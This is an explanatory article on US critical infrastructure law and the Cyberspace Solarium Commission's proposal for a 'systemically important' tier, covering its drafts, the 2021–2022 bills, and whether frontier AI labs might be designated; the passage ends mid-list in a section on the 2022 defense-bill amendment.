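# Systemically important critical infrastructure and whether frontier AI labs should be designated under it

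## Critical infrastructure in United States law, and who protects it

Systemically important critical infrastructure is a proposed legal category in the United States for the small number of facilities, systems and assets whose failure would do the country most harm. The companies that run them would have extra security duties and receive extra government support. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel Congress created to plan the country's defense against cyberattacks, proposed the category in 2020. Since then, the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have also become candidates. The proposal builds on a much wider category, critical infrastructure, which has been part of federal law since 2001 and covers everything from nuclear reactors to hotels.

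### The definition of 2001

United States law defines critical infrastructure as "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United ..." that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Congress passed this definition within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, part of the USA PATRIOT Act.

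Because the definition includes "virtual" systems, it covers software, data and networks as well as dams and electrical substations. "Incapacity" covers a system that stops working even if nobody has physically damaged it. The impact must be "debilitating", but the definition doesn't specify how many deaths or dollars in losses would qualify, so officials have had to set their own thresholds.

An official applying the test considers only what would happen if a system failed, not how likely the failure is or how well the owner guards against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the wording as centered on assets and the predicted results of losing them, an approach that reflects the counterterrorism worries of the time.

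The definition also applies to systems and assets rather than to companies. A railroad may own a few bridges that meet the definition and thousands of miles of track that do not. Federal agencies still have to deal with companies, because private firms own and operate much of the infrastructure and decide how to secure it.

### Sectors, lead agencies and CISA

Presidential directives divide critical infrastructure into sixteen sectors. Each sector has one or two sector risk management agencies, which lead the federal government's security work with that industry.

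| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; Commercial Facilities; Communications; Critical Manufacturing; Dams; Emergency Services; Information Technology; Nuclear Reactors, Materials, and Waste |
| Homeland Security and the General Services Administration | Government Facilities |
| Homeland Security and Transportation | Transportation Systems |
| Defense | Defense Industrial Base |
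| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial Services |
| Agriculture | Food and Agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health Care and Public Health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and Wastewater Systems |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the federal effort to protect critical infrastructure. Congress created it in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA is the lead agency for eight of the sectors, assesses risks that cross from one sector to another, and offers operators free services such as vulnerability scanning and security assessments.

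CISA has few powers to compel anyone. It can issue binding directives about computer security, but only to federal agencies. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet service providers for the identity of a customer whose critical system is exposed online, so that it can warn the owner. A 2022 law required CISA to make companies in all sectors report serious cyber incidents. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 the department was still announcing public meetings to hear comments on it.

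### Voluntary cooperation and binding rules

Operators identify themselves as members of a sector, and their participation is mostly voluntary. Each sector has had a council of companies and trade associations and a matching council of government agencies, which meet to discuss threats and agree on good practice. Many sectors also have a center through which companies share warnings about attacks. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence among the federal services available, often at no charge. The owner remains responsible for assessing and reducing the risk.

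In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework that had allowed the sector councils to meet in private since 2006. Some industries then stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. In 2026 the department announced a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, which keeps the councils and puts CISA in charge of their membership. It lacks the old framework's liability protections, and industry representatives doubt that companies will speak as freely without them.

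Where binding security rules exist, they come from laws separate from the government's list of critical infrastructure sectors, and often a separate regulator enforces them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for instance, imposes extensive safety and reporting requirements on civilian reactors. Many of these date back to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The commission's requirements would bind a reactor's owner even if the government had never drawn up a list of sectors.

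The Transportation Security Administration, better known for screening airline passengers, had authority over pipeline security under the Homeland Security Act of 2002, but for years it left that power unused and encouraged voluntary standards instead. In 2021 a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, hit the Colonial Pipeline Company and disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency then ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments.

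The chemical industry has moved in the opposite direction. CISA ran a compulsory program to keep terrorists from exploiting chemical facilities until the program's legal authority expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate failed. Chemicals remain one of the sixteen sectors, but CISA can now only advise the facilities it once regulated.

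The evidence on whether voluntary cooperation works well enough on its own is thin and not very encouraging. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study which found that companies decided whether to invest in security mainly by weighing their own costs and benefits. Many owners in the study believed that the government would, or should, bear the wider costs to society of a terrorist attack on their facilities. In 2023, Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, found that only one sector risk management agency, the Environmental Protection Agency, had procedures for tracking whether its efforts had any effect. Officials at the lead agencies told the auditors they had little or no dedicated funding for the job.

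### National critical functions

Sectors group companies by industry. Shortly after its founding, CISA drew up a second scheme, a list of 55 national critical functions, based on what the country needs done. A function is on the list if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on the same national interests named in the 2001 definition. CISA sorts the functions into four groups: connect, distribute, manage and supply.

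The wording is close to that of the statute, but it adds "corruption", which matters for computer systems because a corrupted function may keep running and produce wrong results. The 2001 definition refers only to incapacity and destruction.

A port illustrates how the two schemes pick out different companies. In November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told a reporter that if a particular port is especially important, CISA has to talk to the port operator and to the companies that supply its energy and telecommunications (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*).

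On a list of industries, those three companies are in three different sectors: transportation, energy and communications. A company that is middling in its own industry can be one of the most important in the country because of who depends on it. The utility that serves the port might be far down a ranking of power companies by size, but someone who starts with the function of moving cargo by sea reaches it almost at once, since the cranes and gates stop without electricity. The same is true of the telecommunications company if the port has no other way to exchange data with ships and customs officers.

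One example is a fire that broke out at a small natural gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the state's gas distribution system from collapsing, and automakers temporarily shut down production. The utility's own investigation found that it had maintained the equipment properly. Before the fire, few people would have put that station on a list of nationally important sites.

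Tracing dependencies is harder than ranking companies by revenue. It requires information that often only the companies have, and it may have no obvious stopping point, since the port's power company has its own suppliers. The dependencies can also change when a port installs generators or adds a second telecommunications provider. For these reasons, the functions have not replaced the sectors. CISA uses the functions for analysis, but the lead agencies and the councils are still organized by sector.

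### Where frontier AI labs fit

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks in many fields. In late 2026 the leading American labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also train large models.

Such a lab's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a model. A large model has many billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Training requires huge data centers and large amounts of data, but the result is a set of computer files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, but the leading American labs keep the weights of their strongest models secret, which makes those files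 a target for theft.

AI labs have entered the discussion of critical infrastructure because its operators have begun to rely on AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI as becoming essential to managing the electricity grid, keeping transportation safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn depends on data centers, power, water and telecommunications. The paper notes that a failed model at a bank might send a customer a needless fraud alert, while a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water. Such a failure need not begin at the lab that trained the model, so reliance on AI in general does not show that any one lab is critical.

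AI has no critical infrastructure sector of its own. In August 2026, Johnson reported on a campaign to add one to the existing sixteen, but no president had done so by early December. A lab could plausibly count itself in the information technology sector, which includes software developers and service providers. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told Johnson that frontier models would one day be covered, either through a new sector or through an existing one such as information technology.

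New critical infrastructure sectors are hard to establish. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the test that CISA proposed in 2021. A candidate sector must be a group of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions and whose disruption would debilitate the nation. Existing rules must also fall short of managing the risks, and the coordination that comes with sector status must bring a real benefit. The Department of Homeland Security considered sectors for space and the bioeconomy in 2021 and formally recommended neither.

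For now, the labs' place in the federal system is unsettled. The Department of Homeland Security had an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it, but the board ended in March 2025 along with the old council framework. The new councils can include companies in emerging industries, according to AFCEA, an association for defense and communications professionals, so labs might be able to join. CISA has been absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force, Geller (2026) reported in November in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

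### More infrastructure than the government can protect

Early attempts to apply the 2001 definition showed how broad it was. The Department of Homeland Security asked states and territories to nominate important assets for a national database, which grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. It included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear power plants and dams. The department's inspector general found many entries of unclear importance and no assurance that the database included the most important assets. Congress tightened the process in 2007, but the definition has stayed the same.

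Meanwhile CISA, the agency at the center of the system, has been shrinking. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 sought to cut it from 3,294 full-time employees to 2,324, or about 30 percent. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to roll back services for critical infrastructure after budget cuts.

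Even a much larger agency would have to choose which companies in the sixteen sectors to protect first. Jhangiani and Kennis, who both worked for the Solarium Commission at the time, argued in *Protecting the Critical of Critical* (2021) that the term "critical infrastructure" had grown too broad to guide priorities. In their view, the government had no reliable way to identify the most "critical of critical" infrastructure, let alone support and secure it.

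## The Solarium Commission's proposal: who would be designated, what they would owe and what they would get

Jhangiani and Kennis were defending a remedy proposed by the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created through the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. Congress asked the commission which strategy would best defend the United States against serious cyberattacks, and which policies and laws that strategy would need. Senator Angus King of Maine and Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin chaired the commission, and its other members came from Congress, the executive branch and industry. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Executive Summary* (2020) describes more than 300 interviews and a strategy contest modeled on Project Solarium, an exercise President Eisenhower held in 1953 to compare policies toward the Soviet Union.

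The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) published its final report on March 11, 2020, with 82 recommendations. In Recommendation 5.1, it urged Congress to write "systemically important critical infrastructure" into law. The government would designate the companies responsible for the systems and assets that support national critical functions. Those companies would take on additional security requirements and receive the government's full support. President Obama had ordered a list of such companies in 2013, but the commission pointed out that listing a company neither imposed new obligations on it nor gave agencies new resources or powers to help it.

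### From recommendation to draft law

The recommendation is about two pages long. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff turned it into a bill, and the first version appeared in *Legislative Proposals* (July 2020). In an opening letter, executive director Mark Montgomery cautioned that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the text.

The staff later rewrote the bill. The new version is undated, but it must be later than the July 2020 text because it gives a role to the National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in the defense act for fiscal year 2021. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Model Legislative Text*, a web page of draft bills, lists Recommendation 5.1 among the proposals that still need action by Congress.

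The three versions differ on points that matter to a company deciding whether to support the idea.

| | March 2020 report | July 2020 draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for designation | Responsibility for key systems behind certain critical functions | Damage or unauthorized access could cause mass casualties or evacuations, catastrophic economic damage, or severe loss of defense capability | Consequences of impairment for national critical functions |
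| Limit on numbers | None | None | 120 companies at first |
| Who sets the standards | Homeland Security and Defense, with the sector agencies | Secretary of Homeland Security | A council on which each sector has a vote |
| Deadline for sharing intelligence about a threat | None | 30 days, or "promptly" if the threat is imminent | 5 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
| Attacks the liability shield covers | Those by states, terrorists and designated criminal groups | Incidents related to a risk the government has already identified | Any cyber incident |

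The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's later draft sets out the bargain most fully, and the clauses described below come from it unless otherwise noted. The draft is unfinished. Its section on technical assistance contains only a heading and a stray string of characters, one definition breaks off mid-sentence, and several cross-references point to clauses that do not exist.

The proposal, Recommendation 5.1, has lost some of its prominence. The *2024 Annual Report on Implementation*, from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, put it at the top of a list of ten priorities for the next administration and Congress. The 2025 edition listed five priorities, including restoring CISA's staff and budget, but the proposal was not among them.

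### Who would be designated

The secretary of homeland security would have 12 months after the law's enactment to set up a designation procedure, including a way for owners and operators to submit information. The secretary would have to consult the sector risk management agencies, the National Cyber Director and the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council. The department has since ended that council, so Congress would have to name another body in its place.

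The secretary would then designate infrastructure on a rolling basis, considering only how an entity's impairment would affect one or more national critical functions. The likelihood of an attack would not matter, as in the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure. "Impairment" includes the effects of floods and failed software updates as well as hacking, but the duties that follow designation concern only cybersecurity. A company could therefore be designated because the country could not do without one of its buildings, yet owe the government nothing on fire or flood protection.

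The July 2020 draft set a minimum level of harm, such as "an extraordinary number of fatalities" or the failure of a financial market. The later draft replaces that minimum with a cap of 120 companies that own or operate designated infrastructure, so the secretary would have to rank companies rather than apply a threshold. Once the tier is full, another company stays out however much harm its failure would do, unless the secretary removes one. CISA lists 55 national critical functions, so the cap allows about two companies per function. The draft contains no method for comparing, say, a payment network with a maker of hospital supplies, and no explanation of why the cap is 120.

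Four years after enactment, the secretary may raise the cap by up to half, to 180 companies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and publishing the new figure in the Federal Register. At least four years must pass between increases. If the secretary raised the cap by the full half every four years, it would reach 270 companies after eight years and 405 after twelve.

The draft defines systemically important critical infrastructure as a facility, system or asset, and calls the company responsible for it a "covered entity". Since the cap counts companies, an operator with thirty designated sites would count only once toward it. Jhangiani and Kennis considered the focus on systems an improvement on the 2013 order, under which officials ended up listing companies because companies are easier to identify. But the draft gives the secretary the power to designate "entities", so officials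 might well continue to list companies under the new law.

The secretary would keep a register of the designated infrastructure, the companies responsible for it and the people to contact there. The secretary could classify anything in the register except the companies' names in the interest of national security. A customer, an investor or a foreign intelligence service could therefore learn that a company is in the tier without learning which infrastructure put it there.

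Each company must receive notice of its designation, with the reasons, within 30 days. The secretary must give cloud and network providers the names of the designated companies within the same period. The secretary must also reconsider every entry on the register at least once every 12 months.

A company that disagrees with its designation can present evidence to the department and then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It can also contest a decision to remove its designation, which suggests that the drafters expected some companies to want to keep it. During an appeal, the company must continue to meet its duties unless the department or the court ends the designation.

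The July 2020 draft barred the secretary from designating commercial information technology products or supporting services such as maintenance. The later draft has no such bar, so software companies and, in principle, AI labs could be designated. Jhangiani and Kennis thought the 2013 order should not have exempted the technology sector. They cited the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders reached government agencies and companies through updates to a widely used network management program.

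### What designated companies would owe

A new Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Oversight Council would set the performance standards. It would resemble the council of financial regulators that Congress created after the 2008 crisis. The secretary of homeland security would chair it, and each of the sixteen sectors would have one vote. The council could adopt standards only by a majority that included the chair, so the secretary could veto them.

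The head of the agency that regulates security in a sector would cast that sector's vote. If several agencies share the job, one of them would vote after coordinating with the others. The drafters did not provide for a sector in which no agency regulates security, and Jhangiani and Kennis give information technology as an example. The definition that might have settled who votes in such a sector breaks off in midsentence. If each sector's lead agency voted instead, the Department of Homeland Security would hold eight of the sixteen votes, in addition to its veto.

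The council's standards must be stricter than those for companies outside the tier. They must draw on existing industry practice as far as possible and apply to every designated company, regardless of its sector or technology. A standard that suits both a bank and a water utility will probably be rather general. The secretary may add requirements for a particular sector, provided the sector's lead agency and security regulator agree.

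Once the council has adopted the standards, the secretary would have 12 months to turn them into regulations. A designated company would then have to put in place security measures that meet the standards and describe them to the secretary and its regulators. It would also have to keep up-to-date plans for continuing operations during a disruption and for responding to a cyber incident. Every year it would certify in writing that it had developed its security measures and was carrying them out effectively.

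The company writes this certificate itself, and no outside auditor has to confirm it. The main check is the secretary's power to assess selected companies. The grounds for an assessment include a specific risk to the company's systems, reliable intelligence about such a risk, and a reasonable suspicion that the company is not complying. The company must give the assessors reasonable access and receives a copy of their written assessment.

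The council, working through CISA, could also require reports about suppliers. A company might have to identify the technologies its critical systems depend on and explain how it controls their risks. Where possible, it would include a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a common component, the company can use the list to check within hours whether it is exposed. The reports would also cover how far the company's infrastructure supports national critical functions, which the secretary needs to know for the next review of the register.

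A company that breaks the rules would face civil penalties, although the draft leaves the amounts to the regulations. The company's existing security regulator would normally bring the case. The secretary could step in if the company has no such regulator, if the regulator asks, or if the regulator fails to act after the secretary asks it to. Customers and competitors could not sue to enforce the rules.

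Two clauses are meant to limit the burden on companies. If a report that a company already files under another law contains substantially the same information, the secretary must accept it and may not ask for a different version. The secretary must also exempt a company from both the required measures and the annual certificate if the company shows that complying with the standards would not substantially improve the security of its designated infrastructure. The company must show this again at least every three years, or sooner if the secretary has reason to think the situation has changed.

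Companies would hand over a great deal of sensitive information under these rules. The draft gives this information the legal protection that already applies to infrastructure information companies share voluntarily. The secretary and the regulators could still use it to enforce the law against the company that supplied it.

The later draft omits the general duty to report cyber incidents that was in the July 2020 version. The separate 2022 reporting law would fill much of that gap once CISA finishes the rule that puts it into effect.

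### What they would get

The proposal's firmest deadlines concern intelligence. The director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, would have 12 months to set up a routine process for warning designated companies. At least every two years, the director would ask the companies for information to guide what the agencies collect. The director and the secretary of homeland security would also look for technologies, suppliers and government services that several designated companies depend on, since an attacker could use one of these to reach many companies at once.

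If the agencies find information pointing to a credible threat to a designated company or one of those shared dependencies, the director must pass on the appropriate intelligence within five days, or within 24 hours of determining that the threat is imminent. The director may withhold information on national security grounds if the secretary and the National Cyber Director agree, but must review each decision to do so at least every three months. The commission also wanted Congress to remove a legal worry, so the draft states that sharing intelligence with designated companies does not count as favoring one private company over another.

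When the secretary learns of a cyber incident at a designated company, the department would have to contact the company promptly, find out what help it needs and stay in touch until it recovers. The company would have priority for incident response and technical assistance, but could decline both. The secretary would have up to 14 days to warn other designated companies that may be at risk, without naming the victim. Between incidents, the department would rehearse response and recovery plans with the companies. CISA's joint planning office would give them priority in its work "to the extent practicable".

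The liability shield is probably the most valuable item for the companies' lawyers. It would bar any lawsuit, in any court, for harm that a cyber incident directly or indirectly caused. To use it, a company must satisfy four conditions:

- It has security measures in place that meet the council's standards.
- It has submitted its annual certificate or holds an exemption.
- It was in compliance with the standards at the time of the incident.
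- It reported the incident to the director of CISA, unless a federal agency was the first to tell the company about it.

An exemption replaces only the certificate, so an exempt company would still have to show that its measures meet the standards. The shield would therefore be more useful to a company whose security already exceeds the standards than to one for which the standards are a bad fit.

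The shield covers harm from ordinary carelessness, but not from criminal or gross negligence. If a compliant company left an old password active and an intruder used it to shut down a regional fuel supply, filling stations that lost a week's sales could not recover anything unless a court found the lapse grossly negligent. Jhangiani and Kennis described the protection more narrowly than the text does, saying it rests on the assumption that negligence did not cause the attack.

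The shield was narrower in the commission's March 2020 report, covering only attacks by nation-states, terrorist organizations and designated transnational criminal groups. That limit matched the reasoning that a private company should not have to pay for losing to a foreign military. But it would also have made each case depend on proving who the attacker was, which is often slow and uncertain. The later draft removes that problem by covering every "cyber incident", a term it does not define.

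### A pipeline operator, from notice to first certificate

Suppose an imaginary company runs the main fuel pipeline into a large region, and the later draft became law on January 1 of year 1. By the start of year 2, the secretary has a designation procedure and the director of national intelligence has a warning process. On March 1 of year 2, the secretary designates the company's main line and its control center, because transporting materials by pipeline is a national critical function and no other line could carry the same volume.

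The company receives its notice by March 31. Its cloud and network providers learn that it is in the tier, and its name goes into the public part of the register. The company believes tanker trucks and a smaller pipeline could replace most of its deliveries, so it submits figures to the department. The department is unconvinced, and the company sues in Washington but remains designated while the case continues.

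At this stage the company has little to comply with. The council can ask it for reports on its suppliers, but the draft sets no deadline for the standards. If the council adopts them at the start of year 3, the secretary has until the start of year 4 to issue regulations. But from the day it is designated, the company is entitled to intelligence warnings and to priority help after an attack.

When the regulations are issued, the company compares them with what it already does. The secretary must accept its filings under the Transportation Security Administration's 2021 orders where they address the same requirements. The new work might include separating the office network from the computers that control the pumps, so that ransomware on the office network cannot spread to those computers. The company also writes a plan for delivering fuel with manual controls if the control center fails.

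If the regulations require the first certificate by June of year 4, the company signs it about 27 months after its designation. Until then, it can't meet all the conditions of the liability shield. Throughout that time, the public register lists it as one of the most important companies in the country, and anyone it harms through a cyber incident can still sue. The company would be exposed for longer if the council took longer, and the regulators of sixteen sectors may well disagree about a common standard.

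Jhangiani and Kennis used the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline to show what the law would have changed. CISA waited six days for technical details that it could pass on to other companies at risk, and its acting director doubted that Colonial would have contacted the agency if the FBI had not brought them together. Under the later draft, a company that failed to report would lose its shield, which is a strong reason to call CISA. It is less certain that other pipeline operators would benefit, since the draft allows 14 days for warning them, more than twice the delay in the Colonial case. The five-day rule for intelligence would have helped only if the agencies had discovered the criminals' plans beforehand.

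### The argument for the bargain

The commission described the relationship it wanted as a new "social contract" between government and industry. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Much of the harm that cyberattacks could do to the country runs through a small number of companies.
2. Left to themselves, those companies spend too little on security, because other people bear much of the loss.
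3. Even a company that spends enough cannot hold off a foreign state alone.
4. The duties and the support therefore have to come together.

The commission argued that the most important operators are "focal points of leverage", which let an attacker turn one break-in into a national problem. Its clearest example was cloud computing. By 2019, 90 percent of companies used cloud services, and the resulting risk was concentrated in a relatively small number of providers. Because the government's resources are limited, help spread evenly over thousands of operators would do little for any of them.

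Nobody knows in advance exactly where the harm is concentrated. The Michigan gas station that caught fire in 2019 would hardly have made a list of 120 companies on its own. An attacker who can read the public names might also look for an unlisted supplier that serves several of them. The supplier reports and the yearly review are a reasonable answer, because they would reveal some of these dependencies over time and the secretary could adjust the register. An incomplete list can also be useful. These points support having a tier but offer little guidance on how large it should be.

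The claim about underinvestment is standard economics. A pipeline company that shuts down loses its fees, but drivers, airlines and hospitals lose much more, and the company has no financial reason to spend money preventing their losses. The 2011 study of how companies decide on security spending also supports the claim.

The commission conceded that the claim is only partly true of companies that provide essential internet services. They already have good reason to keep their services running, because they lose business during an outage. Protecting data from theft or tampering matters just as much to the country, but the financial benefit is often less obvious to the companies.

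Banks objected that the proposal did not fit them. CyberScoop's *A plan to label companies vulnerable to hacking* quotes a May 2021 letter in which five financial associations told congressional leaders that their members had followed rigorous security rules for more than 20 years and did not need another overseer. Montgomery replied that well-protected banks would probably notice little change, and that industries such as wastewater had much more to improve. The exemption and the rule on duplicate reports partly support him. But if he is right about banks, several of the 120 places might go to companies whose security the law would hardly affect.

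A more awkward problem is that the liability shield, on its own, would worsen underinvestment. Lawsuits can make a company bear losses that would otherwise fall on other people, and the shield would remove that pressure. The proposal addresses this by shielding only companies that meet the standards, so that the standards replace the threat of lawsuits. This is a good answer as long as the standards are demanding and the council keeps them current. If they fell behind attackers' methods, a company could do the minimum, sign its certificate and have less reason than it has today to do more.

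The least controversial step in the argument is that companies need help against foreign states, since only the government can spy on an attacker abroad, impose sanctions or strike back. Eversden (2020) reported that Tom Fanning, a member of the commission and chief executive of the electricity company Southern Company, said existing arrangements had left out the agencies that can hold attackers accountable, such as Cyber Command and the FBI. The proposal can also accommodate the objection that many damaging attacks do not come from states and do not require spies to stop them, because its standards are aimed at ordinary weaknesses and its intelligence support at more capable attackers. Jhangiani and Kennis note, for example, that the attack on Colonial was considered relatively unsophisticated.

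The government's ability to deliver its half is more doubtful. In 2020 the commission admitted that the intelligence agencies lacked the resources to fully support private companies. The situation has since worsened, according to the *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2025). In August 2025 the director of national intelligence announced the closure of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which ended monthly classified briefings for infrastructure operators. The same restructuring plan would cut the director's office staff by 40 percent. CISA, which would collect the council's data and help companies after an attack, has also been losing staff and services.

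Supporters can answer that the list is short because support is scarce, and that a legal deadline is harder to neglect than a promise. But the draft provides no money to back up its deadlines, and a company that receives a warning three weeks late has no remedy. The director of national intelligence would have to report to Congress each year on how well the sharing was going. A company that misses its own obligations, by contrast, faces penalties and may lose its shield. Congress could narrow this difference, for example by suspending some of the companies' duties in any year it did not fund the support.

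The commission argued that the obligations and benefits belong together largely because of trust. Officials want assurance that a company takes its security seriously, and the company wants assurance that the government will use its powers to help. Montgomery presented the package as "an alternative to 'big R' regulation", and the chairmen wrote that they did not want to burden companies with onerous rules. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, said the proposal would regulate many private companies. It was right about the later draft, because mandatory standards, yearly certificates, government assessments and fines are regulation, even if they apply to only 120 companies.

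The obligations and benefits also exist separately. Pipeline operators have had binding security orders since 2021 without a liability shield, and CISA has for years offered free services to companies without imposing obligations in return. Commission leaders King and Montgomery were willing to split the package, praising a 2021 House bill that offered priority services without mandatory requirements (Inside Cybersecurity, *Cyberspace Solarium leaders back Katko bill approach to securing most-critical infrastructure*, 2021). The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favors limited government, called liability protection and certification "vital" and regretted that the bill lacked them, but still urged Congress to pass it and add to it later.

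The liability shield depends most directly on the security standards, because a court needs some measure of good security before it can excuse a company for having met it. The other benefits are linked to the duties mainly for political reasons, since companies are more likely to accept duties if they get something in return. The draft does not make intelligence warnings or priority help conditional on compliance, so a designated company would be entitled to both even if it had never filed a certificate.

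## The bills of 2021 and 2022, and why none became law

Members of Congress tried three times in 2021 and 2022 to write the tier into law. Senator King included it in a broader cybersecurity bill in July 2021, and Representative John Katko, a New York Republican, introduced a separate bill that October. In July 2022 Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who had served on the Solarium Commission, attached a third version to the annual defense bill. Only Langevin's version passed a chamber of Congress. None of the three became law, although all of them left out the mandatory security standards and the liability shield at the center of the commission's proposal.

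### King's bill in the Senate

King introduced the *Defense of United States Infrastructure Act of 2021* (S. 2491) in the U.S. Senate with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors. The bill combined several Solarium proposals, including a grant fund for infrastructure security and a bureau of cybersecurity statistics. One of its five titles dealt with systemically important critical infrastructure.

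Under that title, the secretary of homeland security could have designated companies after developing criteria with the sector risk management agencies and industry. The secretary would have had a year to complete the first list and 90 days to notify each company. Designation would have changed almost nothing for a company, because the bill imposed no duties on it and offered it no help.

Instead, King's bill would have required the secretary to send Congress a plan within 180 days, and every two years after that for ten years, assessing possible benefits and requirements. The benefits included intelligence support and a liability shield, and the requirements included performance standards and further regulation. The first plan was due about six months before the first list, so Congress could have begun debating the requirements before any company knew whether it would have to meet them.

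The secretary would also have had to propose a timeline for extending the list from companies to individual facilities, systems and assets. King and his cosponsors apparently expected the department to find companies easier to identify, as officials had found under President Obama's 2013 order.

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's chairman, reported it to the full Senate on December 19, 2022, with an amendment that replaced the entire text. The new version kept a five-year term for CISA's director and hiring powers for the National Cyber Director, but dropped the title on systemically important infrastructure.

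The committee did not explain the cut in the bill itself. Peters reported the bill with about two weeks left in the Congress. The committee had probably made the cut months earlier, because the replacement text required the National Cyber Director to deliver a report by October 1, 2022, a date that had already passed.

### Katko's bill in the House

Katko, the most senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, introduced H.R. 5491 on October 5, 2021, with Abigail Spanberger, a Virginia Democrat, and Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican. The committee's press release, *Katko, Spanberger Lead Major Effort To Secure Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure* (2021), promised companies benefits "without any additional burden".

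The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* (2021) would have let the director of CISA, rather than the secretary, make the designations. The director would have designated "elements" of critical infrastructure, so one pipeline or data center could qualify without the rest of its owner's business. The director would have had to consult industry on the criteria, including trade organizations whose members were likely to own designated infrastructure.

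Designation would have worked in three steps:

1. The director makes a preliminary decision and notifies the owner.
2. The owner may send additional information.
3. After 30 days the decision becomes final, unless the director concludes from that information that the infrastructure does not meet the criteria.

An owner who ignored the notice would therefore have been put on the list. The bill provided no appeal to a court, but this mattered less because designation would have carried no obligations.

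CISA would have had a year to compile the list and would have sent updates to the congressional committees. Only people who needed the list for official work could have seen it, whereas the Solarium draft would have made the companies' names public. Secrecy would have made the list less useful to attackers, but a hospital or bank could not have used it to learn which of its suppliers the government considered most important.

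The bill would have supported owners mainly by giving them priority. CISA would have sought closer cooperation with them and, when allocating its resources, favored those who cooperated. Its joint planning office would have included owners in exercises and defense planning where practicable. The secretary would also have prioritized owners' applications for the security clearances that employees need to read classified warnings. The bill set no deadline for sharing intelligence, but it would have given CISA 120 days to assess ways of improving intelligence support.

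CyberScoop noted at the time that Katko had left out the "burdens" in the commission's proposal. King and Montgomery were willing to accept that as a first step. At an Aspen Cyber Summit, Yvette Clarke, the New York Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, also praised Katko's work on the issue, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House cyber panel chair Clarke praises Katko proposal*.

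In *Mobilizing Our Cyber Defenses*, her opening statement at a hearing on April 6, 2022, Clarke (2022) argued that besides making a list, Congress also had to decide what designated companies must do and what the government must do for them. She said that none of the government's earlier lists had improved security as much as its creators hoped, and she attributed this to Congress or the administration always putting off the question of benefits and burdens.

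Nextgov's *Partisan Rift Stalls Efforts to Secure Critical Infrastructure from Cyberattack* (2022) described a division between the parties at the hearing. Katko and Garbarino defended CISA's voluntary relationships with companies. Clarke wanted lawmakers to be candid about the limits of voluntary cooperation, and Tina Won Sherman of the Government Accountability Office testified that voluntary cooperation made security standards harder to implement. Katko acknowledged that he and his colleagues had "conflicting opinions" about the right direction.

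King's bill, unlike Katko's, would have required the department to study mandatory standards, which were the point in dispute. Nextgov nevertheless called the two bills identical.

Katko introduced his bill on October 5, 2021, and it was referred the next day to Clarke's subcommittee, which gave her considerable influence over whether it advanced. ProPublica's tracking page, *Securing Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure Act* (2021), lists that referral as the bill's last action.

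### Langevin's amendment to the defense bill

Members of Congress often try to pass proposals that might fail on their own by attaching them to the annual defense act. Langevin chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity and was leaving Congress at the end of 2022. In CyberScoop's *Langevin pushes for critical infrastructure protections in annual defense bill*, he presented the amendment as a partnership that would give important companies more government support "without overburdensome regulation".

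The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54* (2022) called the designated companies "systemically important entities", the name that federal policy later adopted. The secretary, acting through CISA, would have had a year to set criteria and could have designated up to 200 companies. After four years, the secretary could have raised that cap by up to 50 percent, to 300 companies.

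The companies' main duty would have been to report on what they depend on. CISA would have had two years to write the reporting rules, which could require a company to:

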